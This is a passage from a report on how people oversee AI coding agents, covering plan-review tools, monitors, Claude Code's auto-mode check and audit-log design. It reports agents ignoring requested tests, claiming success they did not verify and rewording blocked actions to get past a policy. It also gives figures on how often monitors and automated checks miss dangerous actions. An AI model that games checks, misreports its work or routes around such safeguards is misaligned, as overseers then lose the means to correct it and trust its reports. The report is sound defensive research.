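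Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. Most tests also last a single session (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*), so they can't show whether people keep thinking harder once they are used to the interruption.

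Answering first is less practical in code review because the reviewer would have to write the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests lighter versions, such as naming the failure you expect before seeing the test results, or giving a reason based on evidence before accepting a risky change. A developer who had to list everyone who should still get the shop's newsletter might have thought of the oldest customers. But the book warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text, much as Bainbridge's plant operators wrote down numbers without noticing them. It also warns that adding such a step without relaxing an impossible deadline could leave even less time to think about the most serious cases. Nobody has yet shown that forcing designs help people review agents' code.

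### Questioning the plan

Interrupting people at the plan stage is more practical because there is less to read and nothing to undo. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

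People asked to consider the assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people asked to consider changes, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants seems to show a worse result, with the odds of an accurate judgement in the assumptions group 0.45 times those in the group without questions. However, the model ranks all four groups in the exact reverse of their raw order, and it also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. The most likely explanation is that the model was predicting inaccurate judgements by mistake. If so, the questions about assumptions did help, but the analysis would have to be rerun to confirm this.

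Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) apply a similar idea to coding agents in *WAYPOINT*. They first interviewed 10 software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or accepted plans without scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Claude Code's users reject two plans in five, but people can evidently reject that many without closely reading the ones they accept. Even close reading can miss a flaw. One interviewee's agent had planned something that a network restriction made impossible, and another team had documented that restriction deep in its own wiki.

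Their tool, Waypoint, makes the agent list its assumptions and label each one as something it found in the code, a claim from a named source, a guess it will test later or an unsupported assertion. The plan also shows the main decisions, the alternatives the agent rejected and the criteria for accepting each stage, and it hides detail that only the agent needs. A reviewer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a criterion. For the newsletter job, the plan might have included the assumption that every open account is marked "active", and a developer who knew this was false could have rejected it before the agent wrote any code. Waypoint treats assumptions as accepted unless the reviewer objects, because reviewers who had to confirm each one could start doing so out of habit.

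Felder and colleagues then asked 16 people, mostly professional developers, to plan two features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. Each person used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. Agents later carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help.

| | Ordinary planning mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
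| Separate comments and requests from reviewers | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for the agent to write the code | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of writing the code | $3.29 | $4.15 |

The longer review time includes time the agent spent revising. Reviewers clearly paid more attention to what the software should do and how to check it, and less to how the plan looked. But the plans contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers caught more of an agent's mistakes with Waypoint.

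Participants scored about the same on a three-question quiz after using each tool, but they trusted Waypoint more and were more willing to let the agent carry out its plan (an average rating of 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). The improved trace display similarly raised people's confidence when they missed errors. With Waypoint, some of the confidence may be deserved, because participants had asked for more tests and three questions are too few to measure understanding well.

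All 32 implementations passed every test that Felder and colleagues wrote for the two features. So did 16 that agents produced with no plan, which means the tests were too easy to show whether planning helped. One agent in the ordinary mode stopped after writing the server code, left out the web and mobile parts of its plan, and still passed.

With the ordinary planning mode, the agent wrote 18 changes requested by a reviewer into the plan, then ignored or only partly followed seven of them. Six of the seven were tests, final checks or delivery of the work in stages. Someone who read the plan but didn't check the work, as several of the interviewed developers did, would have believed that those checks took place. Waypoint had a better record, but its review screen may have little to do with that, because Waypoint also instructs the agent to work through the acceptance criteria as it writes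 the code. A team could try those instructions alone and avoid the extra ten minutes of review.

### Pointing reviewers to undisclosed decisions

Agents also make decisions that were never in the plan. A monitor, here, is a model that reads an agent's work and shows the reviewer any important choices the agent made but did not report, with the evidence for each. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests monitors on three sets of 100 software tasks.

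In one set, 484 conditions were deleted from the task documents but the code that implements them was left in place, so the monitor has to find behaviour that the instructions don't cover. Another set contains 500 changes to working code that contradict the instructions but still pass the existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct now accepts answers with a similar meaning. The last set uses real sessions in which a user objected to the agent's decision, such as a clean-up that would delete saved data. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection.

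Sun and colleagues tested eight models with and without an "evidence graph". Software builds the graph by using fixed rules to group related code, or related requests, actions and responses, and recording how the groups are connected. The monitor then reads an organised selection of this material with links to the originals. The averages below are calculated from each model's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

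| What the monitor has to locate | Average without the graph | Average with the graph | Best model with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for a condition missing from the instructions | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Code that silently contradicts the instructions | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Evidence of a decision the user later objected to | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

In the last row, the best monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in only 61% of the sessions. Finding the right code is also easier than explaining it. The average score for describing what a silent change did rose only from 0.41 to 0.44 with the graph.

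Monitors performed worst on long inputs, which are also the hardest for people to read. Without the graph, three of the models gave a correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. With the graph, the average for the longest third rose to 53%.

AgentMonBench scores monitors, not the reviewers who would use them. A monitor could help reviewers catch more errors in total even if it made them neglect everything it didn't flag. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 30% of an agent's bad decisions. With a monitor that flags 60% of them, the reviewer might catch 80% of the flagged decisions and only 10% of the others, or 52% in total. If reviewers acted on only a third of the monitor's warnings, perhaps because most were false, the total would fall to 24%. These figures are invented, and finding the true ones would require an experiment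 with real reviewers.

Sun and colleagues tested the method in use by adding the graph and a set of review instructions to Codex and running five research tasks based on known problems. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five cases with the monitor and in none without it. In one case, the agent's checks of an outside service passed because they reused a stored response, and the monitor flagged that nothing had tested the live connection. The results show that the method can work, but five selected cases are not enough to estimate how often it would.

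### Leaving routine approvals to an automated check

Claude Code's auto mode removes most of the reviewer's decisions instead of trying to improve them. Without further review, the agent can read and search files, take actions that a user's narrow rules allow, and edit files inside the project folder. People can inspect and reverse these edits later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to an automated check. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the check.

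The check has two stages. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, a quick filter wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower stage then reconsidered the actions the filter had stopped, which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the share of missed dangerous actions to 17%.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from misleading the check with its explanations. In the newsletter example, the check would have received the command and its address without the reassuring description "clean up test data". However, the check can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job by number, the check can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

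In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. People also misread requests this way, but the user who made the request knows what it meant.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. The person therefore takes over when the agent has repeatedly tried something questionable, and they may not have been watching for hours. Only blocked actions count towards these limits, so a dangerous action that the check approves doesn't trigger the fallback.

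*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use auto mode. The article is on Anthropic's site and features satisfied customers, but it also describes when they turn the feature off. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode, but approves reviews of other people's code himself before the agent sends them. Chad Kunsman at Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when a session affects production infrastructure.

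Choices like Kunsman's are sensible, but they make the two modes hard to compare. They could explain the whole gap in Anthropic's flagged sessions, where serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). Suppose such harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on production systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, in either mode. If production work made up 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged auto mode sessions, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even if the check prevented nothing.

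The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic examined, but differences in the work could still explain it, since riskier work can produce more harm at every level. Adjusting for the kind of system would help if the records included it. Randomly assigning the mode to users with no preference would be better, because the two groups would then have about the same mix of work. Anthropic had a good opportunity to do this when it changed the default in August.

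Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May contained a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of n harmless actions is 1 − 0.996ⁿ. This reaches 10% at about 26 actions, and many coding sessions are longer. Kunsman says the blocks he encountered were justified, so the check probably does stop some bad actions at Gusto. Someone would have to review a sample of the blocks to estimate how many.

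Tests with deliberate attacks provide some better evidence. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, and the share that the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the check. Another test provides less evidence because there was almost nothing for the check to stop. None of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through malicious text in the material they read succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check.

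Auto mode may also move some of the review work to pull requests. According to Anthropic, business customers who use it produce about 25% more of them. These customers chose auto mode and may have been more productive anyway, but if it does cause the increase, reading the extra pull requests will take up some of the time it saved reviewers.

### Planted errors, rotation and audits

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing human reviewers by inserting known errors into agents' output, and giving those who miss the errors a break, a different task or more training. They also propose rotating reviewers, and auditing past decisions to see whether reviewers spend less time on each one or disagree with the agent less often as they get tired. They did not test whether these measures help people review agents.

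Planted errors are the most useful of these ideas because they measure the catch rate, which ordinary records can't do. About 20 per reviewer would be enough to identify the weakest reviewers. If Ana, the invented reviewer introduced at the start, caught 16 of 20, her true catch rate would probably be between 58% and 92%. If Ben caught 2 of 20, his would probably be between 3% and 30%. Smaller differences, such as a decline from 80% to 70%, would take hundreds of planted errors to detect reliably, so a company could track them more easily for a whole team than for one person.

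Telling reviewers which errors they missed may also make them better at reviewing, as it perhaps did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. But reviewers might learn to recognise the planted kind of error and neglect others. Planted errors also have to be harmless. That is easy with a permission prompt, where only the displayed text has to change, but a defect planted in a pull request could reach customers if nobody removed it in time.

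The case for rotating reviewers depends on how much attention they lose over a session. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline among Anthropic's paid testers, replacing each reviewer after a few prompts would only return the catch rate to its early level of about 17%. Rotation could also make review worse if the new reviewer knows less about the system. A new reviewer at the online shop would be alert but would not know that its oldest customers have an empty field in their accounts.

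Long runs of approvals are weak evidence of carelessness. Someone who approves 97% of prompts has about a 22% chance of approving the next 50 in a row (0.97⁵⁰), even if they read every one. Auditing a random sample of approvals isn't very efficient. If one approval in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of containing any. Re-examining irreversible actions makes more sense. If those make up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, an auditor could read all 80 in a set of 10,000 approvals.

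Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge reviewers' performance. Monitoring could also distort the reviews. A reviewer who knows that the company tracks time per decision can leave the window open while doing something else, so the recorded time is longer than the actual review.

### Does using agents erode the skill to review them?

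Measuring reviewers won't help much if they are gradually losing the ability to do the job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that they are, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". People learn to recognise mistakes by doing the work themselves. When an agent does the work, they get less practice, and newcomers may never learn the skill properly. Meanwhile, the errors the agent still makes are the unusual ones that take the most skill to catch. If its developers then train it on these weaker reviewers' approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans, which reviewers approve with even less thought.

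The evidence that skill matters is stronger than the evidence that using agents reduces it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the better programmers fixed more of the silent defects. On loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, developers' accounts of feeling distant from their code, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The reduced connectivity may only show that the writers were doing less of the work. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to test people without AI, before and after months of use. Participants' experience with agents made no detectable difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which is slight evidence against a large and rapid loss.

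One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions in the middle of a long run. This is a good reason to think reviewing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it. Their second reply, that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt, is more persuasive because a reviewer's idea of where an agent goes wrong can be out of date within months.

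If reviewers lose skill by relying on AI, the obvious remedy is practice. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* recommends the same and compares it to requiring pilots to fly without the autopilot. It suggests that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what is missing from them. Neither publication tests how much practice people would need. An afternoon a week would take about a tenth of a developer's working time, which is a lot if the loss of skill turns out to be small.

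Another response is to accept some loss of skill and ask people for fewer, more important decisions. Someone with an hour a day for reviewing could spend 18 seconds on each of 200 prompts or ten minutes on each of six decisions. Ten minutes is enough to open the database and see what a command would delete. Mitchell and colleagues also support this approach, describing expert attention as scarce and recommending limiting what agents may do alone, checking routine matters automatically, and reviewing related actions together.

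Making fewer decisions should reduce fatigue, but it won't preserve skill and may leave people with less practice. People also don't automatically use the time they save. In Yan's experiment, those who set rules in advance saw fewer prompts but stopped a smaller share of the unwanted actions. The approach also depends on something else to choose the right six decisions, and even the best monitors in AgentMonBench found no correct evidence in about two-fifths of the real sessions.

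The two ideas would be fairly easy to test together. A company could randomly assign some of its developers to approve individual actions and others to review a few selected decisions, and have half of each group write some code without an agent every week. After six months, the company could plant errors to see who catches more of them, and run a debugging exercise without AI to see who has lost skill.

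## What an agent's log must record

Many measures in the previous section depend on good logs. An auditor can't re-examine a command that the log leaves out, and a monitor can't point reviewers to evidence that was never saved.

A log can be very long and still lack what an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so an auditor could not tell what the call did. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, no matter how many other events the log records. A log without database addresses, for example, could not show whether the newsletter agent used only the test database. It therefore makes sense to choose the fields based on how reviews have failed.

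### The fields and the failures behind them

The log should contain the user's instructions word for word, every version of the plan, and which version the user accepted. Agents in Felder and colleagues' experiment sometimes ignored changes they had written into the plan. Anyone can find such discrepancies by comparing the accepted plan with the logged actions, unless the software has overwritten the plan with a later version.

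The log should also record each assumption the agent makes and the source of that assumption. The agent that cleared the disk assumed that a folder called "export_tmp" was disposable. If the log had included the entry "source: folder name", a reviewer would have seen at once that the evidence was weak. But an agent's list of its assumptions will never be complete, so the software should also save a copy of every file, web page and message the agent reads. At the university's security centre, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. A simple text search of saved copies would have shown that the address wasn't in anything the agent had read.

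For each tool call, the log must record the exact command with all its arguments, the raw output and any error code. Sun and colleagues treat each call and its result as one piece of evidence, which makes it easy to catch an agent that reports "All tests pass" after only searching the test files.

The program running an agent should write one log entry before each action and another after it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of an agent that asks a service to open a support ticket. The service creates the ticket, but the program crashes before it saves the reply. If the log already contains the request, whoever restarts the agent knows to check for a ticket before asking for another. If the program was holding log entries in memory to write them in batches, the crash may have erased the request as well.

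A command's output doesn't always show what the command changed, as in the disk-clearing case, so the log must also record the system's state before and after the command runs.

Logging failed and blocked attempts is as important as logging successful ones. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent tries again with different wording, which a person approves. If the log held only the final email, an auditor would not see the block and could not tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy. A missing approval entry is also ambiguous, because the approval may never have happened or the software may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase so that gaps are visible.

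The log must record the model and its version, the version of the surrounding software, the account the agent used, and that account's permissions at the time, because all of these can change between the run and the audit. The permissions may be the audit's main finding. For example, the newsletter agent's account could evidently change the live database, which the agent had no need to do.

The log must record the test results, the version of the code the tests ran on, and what the tests leave uncovered. Software can list the lines of code that no test ran, but this would not have exposed the error in the newsletter filter, because the tests ran the faulty line. It would be more useful to list each requirement next to the inputs that tested it, though somebody would have to write down the requirements first.

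When several agents work together, each log entry should record which agent handed over the task and the message it sent. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which then calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only that call, an auditor can see which agent made it but not why.

### A complete record of one command

The table below is an invented record of the newsletter agent's delete command.

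| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Run 412, entry 37 | Agent's software |
| Instruction | "Stop sending newsletters to people who have closed their accounts" | Agent's software |
| Plan | Developer D-17 accepted version 2 at 13:41. Step 2: "Clear leftover rows from the test database" | Approval service |
| Agent | shop-agent 2.4, using Model X version 3.1 | Agent's software |
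| Linked agents | None | Agent's software |
| Account | shop_admin, with permission to read and change live data | Database server |
| Sources read | settings.env, saved copy 5b2e, which lists both database addresses | Agent's software |
| Assumption | "The first address is the test database" (no check) | Agent |
| Description | "clean up test data" | Agent |
| Exact command | DELETE FROM signups WHERE source = 'import' | Database server |
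| Target | db-live.shop.example | Database server |
| Prompt on screen | Command, target and description, all visible without scrolling | Approval service |
| Review | On screen from 14:02:10. D-17 chose "allow once" at 14:02:14, opened nothing and gave no reason | Approval service |
| Raw result | DELETE 1204, no error, finished at 14:02:15 | Database server |
| State | 48,310 rows before, 47,106 after | Database server |
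| Recovery | Last backup at 02:00 | Backup service |
| Tests | None cover this command | Agent's software |
| Fingerprints | Previous entry c3d9, this entry 41fa | Log service |

The plan field lists the test database, but the target field lists the live one. A program could compare these two fields and block the command before it runs, without relying on anyone to notice the mismatch. An auditor could find every similar case across thousands of runs with a single search.

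### Who should write the log

The agent supplied only two entries in this record, the assumption and the description, and both were wrong. An agent's notes come from the same model and context that may already have caused it to make a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends taking proof that a step is complete from where the step took effect, such as a tool's response, the identifier of a saved code change, or a separate check of the system.

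An agent's stated reasoning has the same weakness, since a model can write "I have confirmed the address" whether or not it opened the settings file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, by Stephanie Jarmak, examines 1,705 passages of visible reasoning from 199 traces. In those passages, the agents never named the two tools they used most, and 65 times they said they intended to find references but did not then use the tool built for that purpose. They may have found the references another way, but their reasoning was not a reliable account of their actions.

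Passi and Singh call an agent's narration a poor substitute for a record that people can audit. The narration is still worth storing, as long as the log labels it as the agent's own statement. It can show what persuaded a reviewer, as it did in Grigorev's case.

The harness, the software that calls tools on the model's behalf, is a better source than the agent, but its record can be wrong too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five harnesses on 14 tasks and kept a second record outside each harness. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved a record that lacked tool calls the model had made. For example, when the model sent three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection, so the record looked complete.

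People often miss such problems when reading. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and showed readers the altered and original records one at a time. Three readers, deciding by majority vote, identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

A mechanical comparison with the second record did much better. In the strictest test, for which the researchers fixed the rules before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but, with the exceptions the researchers had listed in advance, also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, so a company that sets up such a comparison should expect to spend some time adjusting it.

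The second record should cover what happens on the computer as well as the messages between the harness and the model. Dai and colleagues also set up a harness that changed failing test results to passes before the model saw them. The message record contained the same false result as the harness's own record. But a separate record of the programs that ran included the test's error code and exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. In the shop, the database server could provide the second record, since every database command has to reach it.

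### Recording the review

A record of a review should give the reviewer's name, the time, what they decided and any reason they gave. It should also show what the reviewer saw, how long it was on the screen and what they opened.

The software should save the approval prompt exactly as the reviewer saw it, because the text on the screen can differ from the command that runs, as it did in Anthropic's test with planted commands. In real use, such a difference could hide a dangerous command behind a harmless description. An auditor also needs to know whether the software cut off a long command, or whether the reviewer had to scroll to see the address.

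An approval should apply to specific details, so that an agent can't get permission for one action and then take another. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and attachment of each external email before its agent sends it. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway that delivers the mail each keep records.

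For one email, all three records contain the same recipient and attachment, and the server's entry shows that a user approved them four seconds before delivery, so that email complied with the policy. For another, the agent's record contains a click on a confirmation button in its own chat window, but the server's record has no matching approval. If the server's record is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim that it always follows the policy. For a third email, the firm has lost the server's record for the relevant hour. Zhao and colleagues argue that an auditor should call this case undecidable, because a missing entry in a damaged record doesn't prove that nobody approved the email.

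The log should include requests that people rejected, changed or left unanswered, since a record of only completed actions would not show the mistakes a reviewer caught. It should also mark approvals that came from a standing rule or an automated check. Otherwise an auditor might credit a person with a decision that nobody made at the time.

A record of how long each approval took is better evidence of careless review than of careful review. A person who accepts a 400-line change after two seconds can't have read it, but someone who accepts it after ten minutes may have spent most of that time on something else. A quick approval can also be reasonable, since a developer can recognise a request to list files in about a second. An auditor therefore has to compare the time with the length and risk of what was on the screen.

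Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even a careful record can't show what the reviewer understood. It is also unclear whether such records would predict missed errors, since even eye movements did not predict them reliably in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

A log of every pause and click would also add to the workplace surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge as a risk. An employer who used it to rank reviewers by speed, for example, would reward the quick approvals that the log is supposed to expose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that identifiers can reveal sensitive relationships between users, agents and actions, and that a central store of traces could become a tool of unlimited surveillance without limits on access and retention.

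A company can reduce this risk by recording a few events instead of every keystroke, replacing names with codes, and reporting times only for whole teams. It could let investigators look up an individual only after an incident. Codes give little protection in a team of three, so the company also needs a firm rule against using the data in performance reviews. Much of the log's value doesn't depend on individual data. For example, if nine in ten reviewers never open the details of one kind of request, the company should probably redesign it.

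### Tamper evidence with a hash chain

Somebody with access to the log may want to change it after a mistake. A hash function helps to reveal such changes. It turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple log that works this way and uses the fixed word "GENESIS" as the previous fingerprint for the first entry. The table applies the formula to three entries, using invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones.

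| Entry | Text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer allows the command | H(GENESIS ‖ r₁) = 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Database deletes 1,204 rows | H(7c1e ‖ r₂) = b05a | 19d3 |
| 3 | Agent reports that it cleaned up test data | H(b05a ‖ r₃) = e482 | 6f70 |

Suppose someone changes "1,204 rows" to "12 rows". A program that recalculates the chain gets 19d3 for entry 2 but finds b05a in the log, so it reports a mismatch. If the person also replaces b05a with 19d3, the mismatch moves to entry 3. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every later fingerprint.

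Anyone who controls the whole log can easily do that. The chain protects against it only if someone else holds a copy of the last fingerprint, e482. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) makes this point about a privileged user who rewrites an entire audit database, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar one about any log that the operator keeps within its own systems. An outside copy is also needed to reveal whether someone has deleted entry 3, because the first two entries would still form a valid chain.

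A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software wrote an entry for every action. Dai and colleagues added a chain to one harness's record, then made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. In an example Zhao and colleagues constructed, the agent's signed and chained log lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. Only comparing the log with the gateway reveals the fourth email.

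These protections add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record of it.

### How many runs to audit

A good log still needs a reader, and few companies can read every run. Let p be the share of runs that are bad, d the chance that an auditor recognises a bad run when reading it, and n the number of runs the auditor reads, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one bad run is

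1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 1% of runs are bad, an auditor who reads 100 runs and recognizes every bad one has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor recognizes a bad run only 13.6% of the time (d = 0.136), the chance falls to 1 − 0.99864¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. That rate is the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers stopped at a permission prompt. It is only an illustration, since an auditor with a full log and plenty of time may do far better.

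To have a 95% chance of finding a bad run, the perfect auditor would need to read 299 runs and the weaker one about 2,200. If each reads 100 runs and finds nothing, the perfect auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all runs are bad, while the weaker one can be equally confident only that the share is below about 22%.

Having a second auditor of the same ability reread the same 100 runs would raise the chance of finding a bad one from 13% to about 22%, if the two miss errors independently. Having the second auditor read 100 new runs instead would raise it to about 24%. In practice, two people tend to miss the same difficult errors, so reading new runs is probably a better use of the time.

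Choosing the runs carefully helps much more. Suppose one run in ten includes an irreversible action and all the bad runs are in this group. Then p is 10% within the group, and the weaker auditor's chance of finding a bad run among 100 rises to about 75%. But the auditor can select these runs only if the log contains the exact commands. If the log lacks the field that would reveal a fault, the auditor can't find that fault, and d is zero for it.

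### What current tools record

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes governing agents through activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring for clear violations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nobody has measured how much harm these methods prevent.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has published conventions that give the fields in AI logs common names so that tools from different companies can exchange records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development", meaning that it is not yet stable. For a tool call, it always requires only the type of operation. It recommends adding the tool's name and an identifier, but developers have to opt in to record the arguments and the result. By default, software that follows the conventions records no instructions,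 inputs or outputs, because these are often large and sensitive.

With those defaults, the record of the shop's delete command might contain little more than "execute_tool", a tool name such as "run_sql", an identifier and two timestamps. It would help an engineer find out why the agent was slow, but it would not contain the command or the database address. The fields for a tool call also don't include who approved it. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a commentary on the conventions, notes that they identify which agent ran but not who authorised it to act. The conventions now have their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, so later versions may differ.

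Other proposals have similar gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that a September 2026 draft internet standard on agents' identities lists seven minimum fields for an audit. These fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

Products vary in how much they save. GitHub's session logs should cover a good deal of what its Copilot coding agent did. But Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept a protected log that the framework wrote about itself, and the other thirteen kept not even that. A model from another company reached the same verdict on 15 of the 16.

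### Storage, secrets and personal data

Text logs are easy to store but slow to read. Passi and Singh describe a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. They contain 7,230 words, which would fill less than a tenth of a megabyte but take about half an hour to read.

Keeping a second record takes more storage. The one Dai and colleagues kept needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times their space because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. Screenshots and database copies need far more space. For routine commands, a row count or a fingerprint of the affected file may be enough. Before a deletion, the software should copy the affected rows, because a row count can't restore the shop's customer records.

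How long a company keeps its logs depends partly on the law and partly on how late people discover problems. Anthropic found out in August about an incident from January. If it had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have had no logs from January to search.

Exact commands often contain passwords. The log should show which credential the agent used, but never the password itself. Kodathala's system does this by having agents refer to secrets by name. A separate service supplies the real value only after it has authorised the action, so the password never appears in the agent's command. If software has to remove a secret from the text, it should leave a visible mark, or an auditor may think the command never contained a secret.

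Raw results can also include customers' names, addresses and messages. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the log. A company can then give engineers access to the log without exposing customers' data.

Deleting personal data could break a hash chain, because the fingerprints depend on every entry. To avoid this, the shop can store the personal data elsewhere and include only its fingerprint in the chain. If a customer asks the shop to delete their data, it can erase the stored copy and still verify the chain. Kodathala's system similarly clears encrypted content without removing the entries.

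A fingerprint may still identify someone if the original data is easy to guess. Anyone with a list of email addresses could calculate a fingerprint for each and look for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a random value to the data before calculating the fingerprint, and erase that value when it erases the data. An auditor could then confirm that the entry existed and where it came in the run, but not what the agent read or changed.

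## What law and technical standards require

No law yet makes companies keep all the records described above. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires logs and human oversight, and it mentions automation bias by name. But these requirements do not apply yet, and they will cover only "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that leaves out most coding agents.

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The original date for the Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

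### The duties and who has them

The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both.

Providers must build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify situations that could create a risk or substantially change the system, support monitoring once the system is on the market, and help deployers monitor it in use. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified each match.

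Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system safely, among other things. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system. For biometric matches, two competent people must separately confirm the result before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 does not require a second person for any other kind of system.

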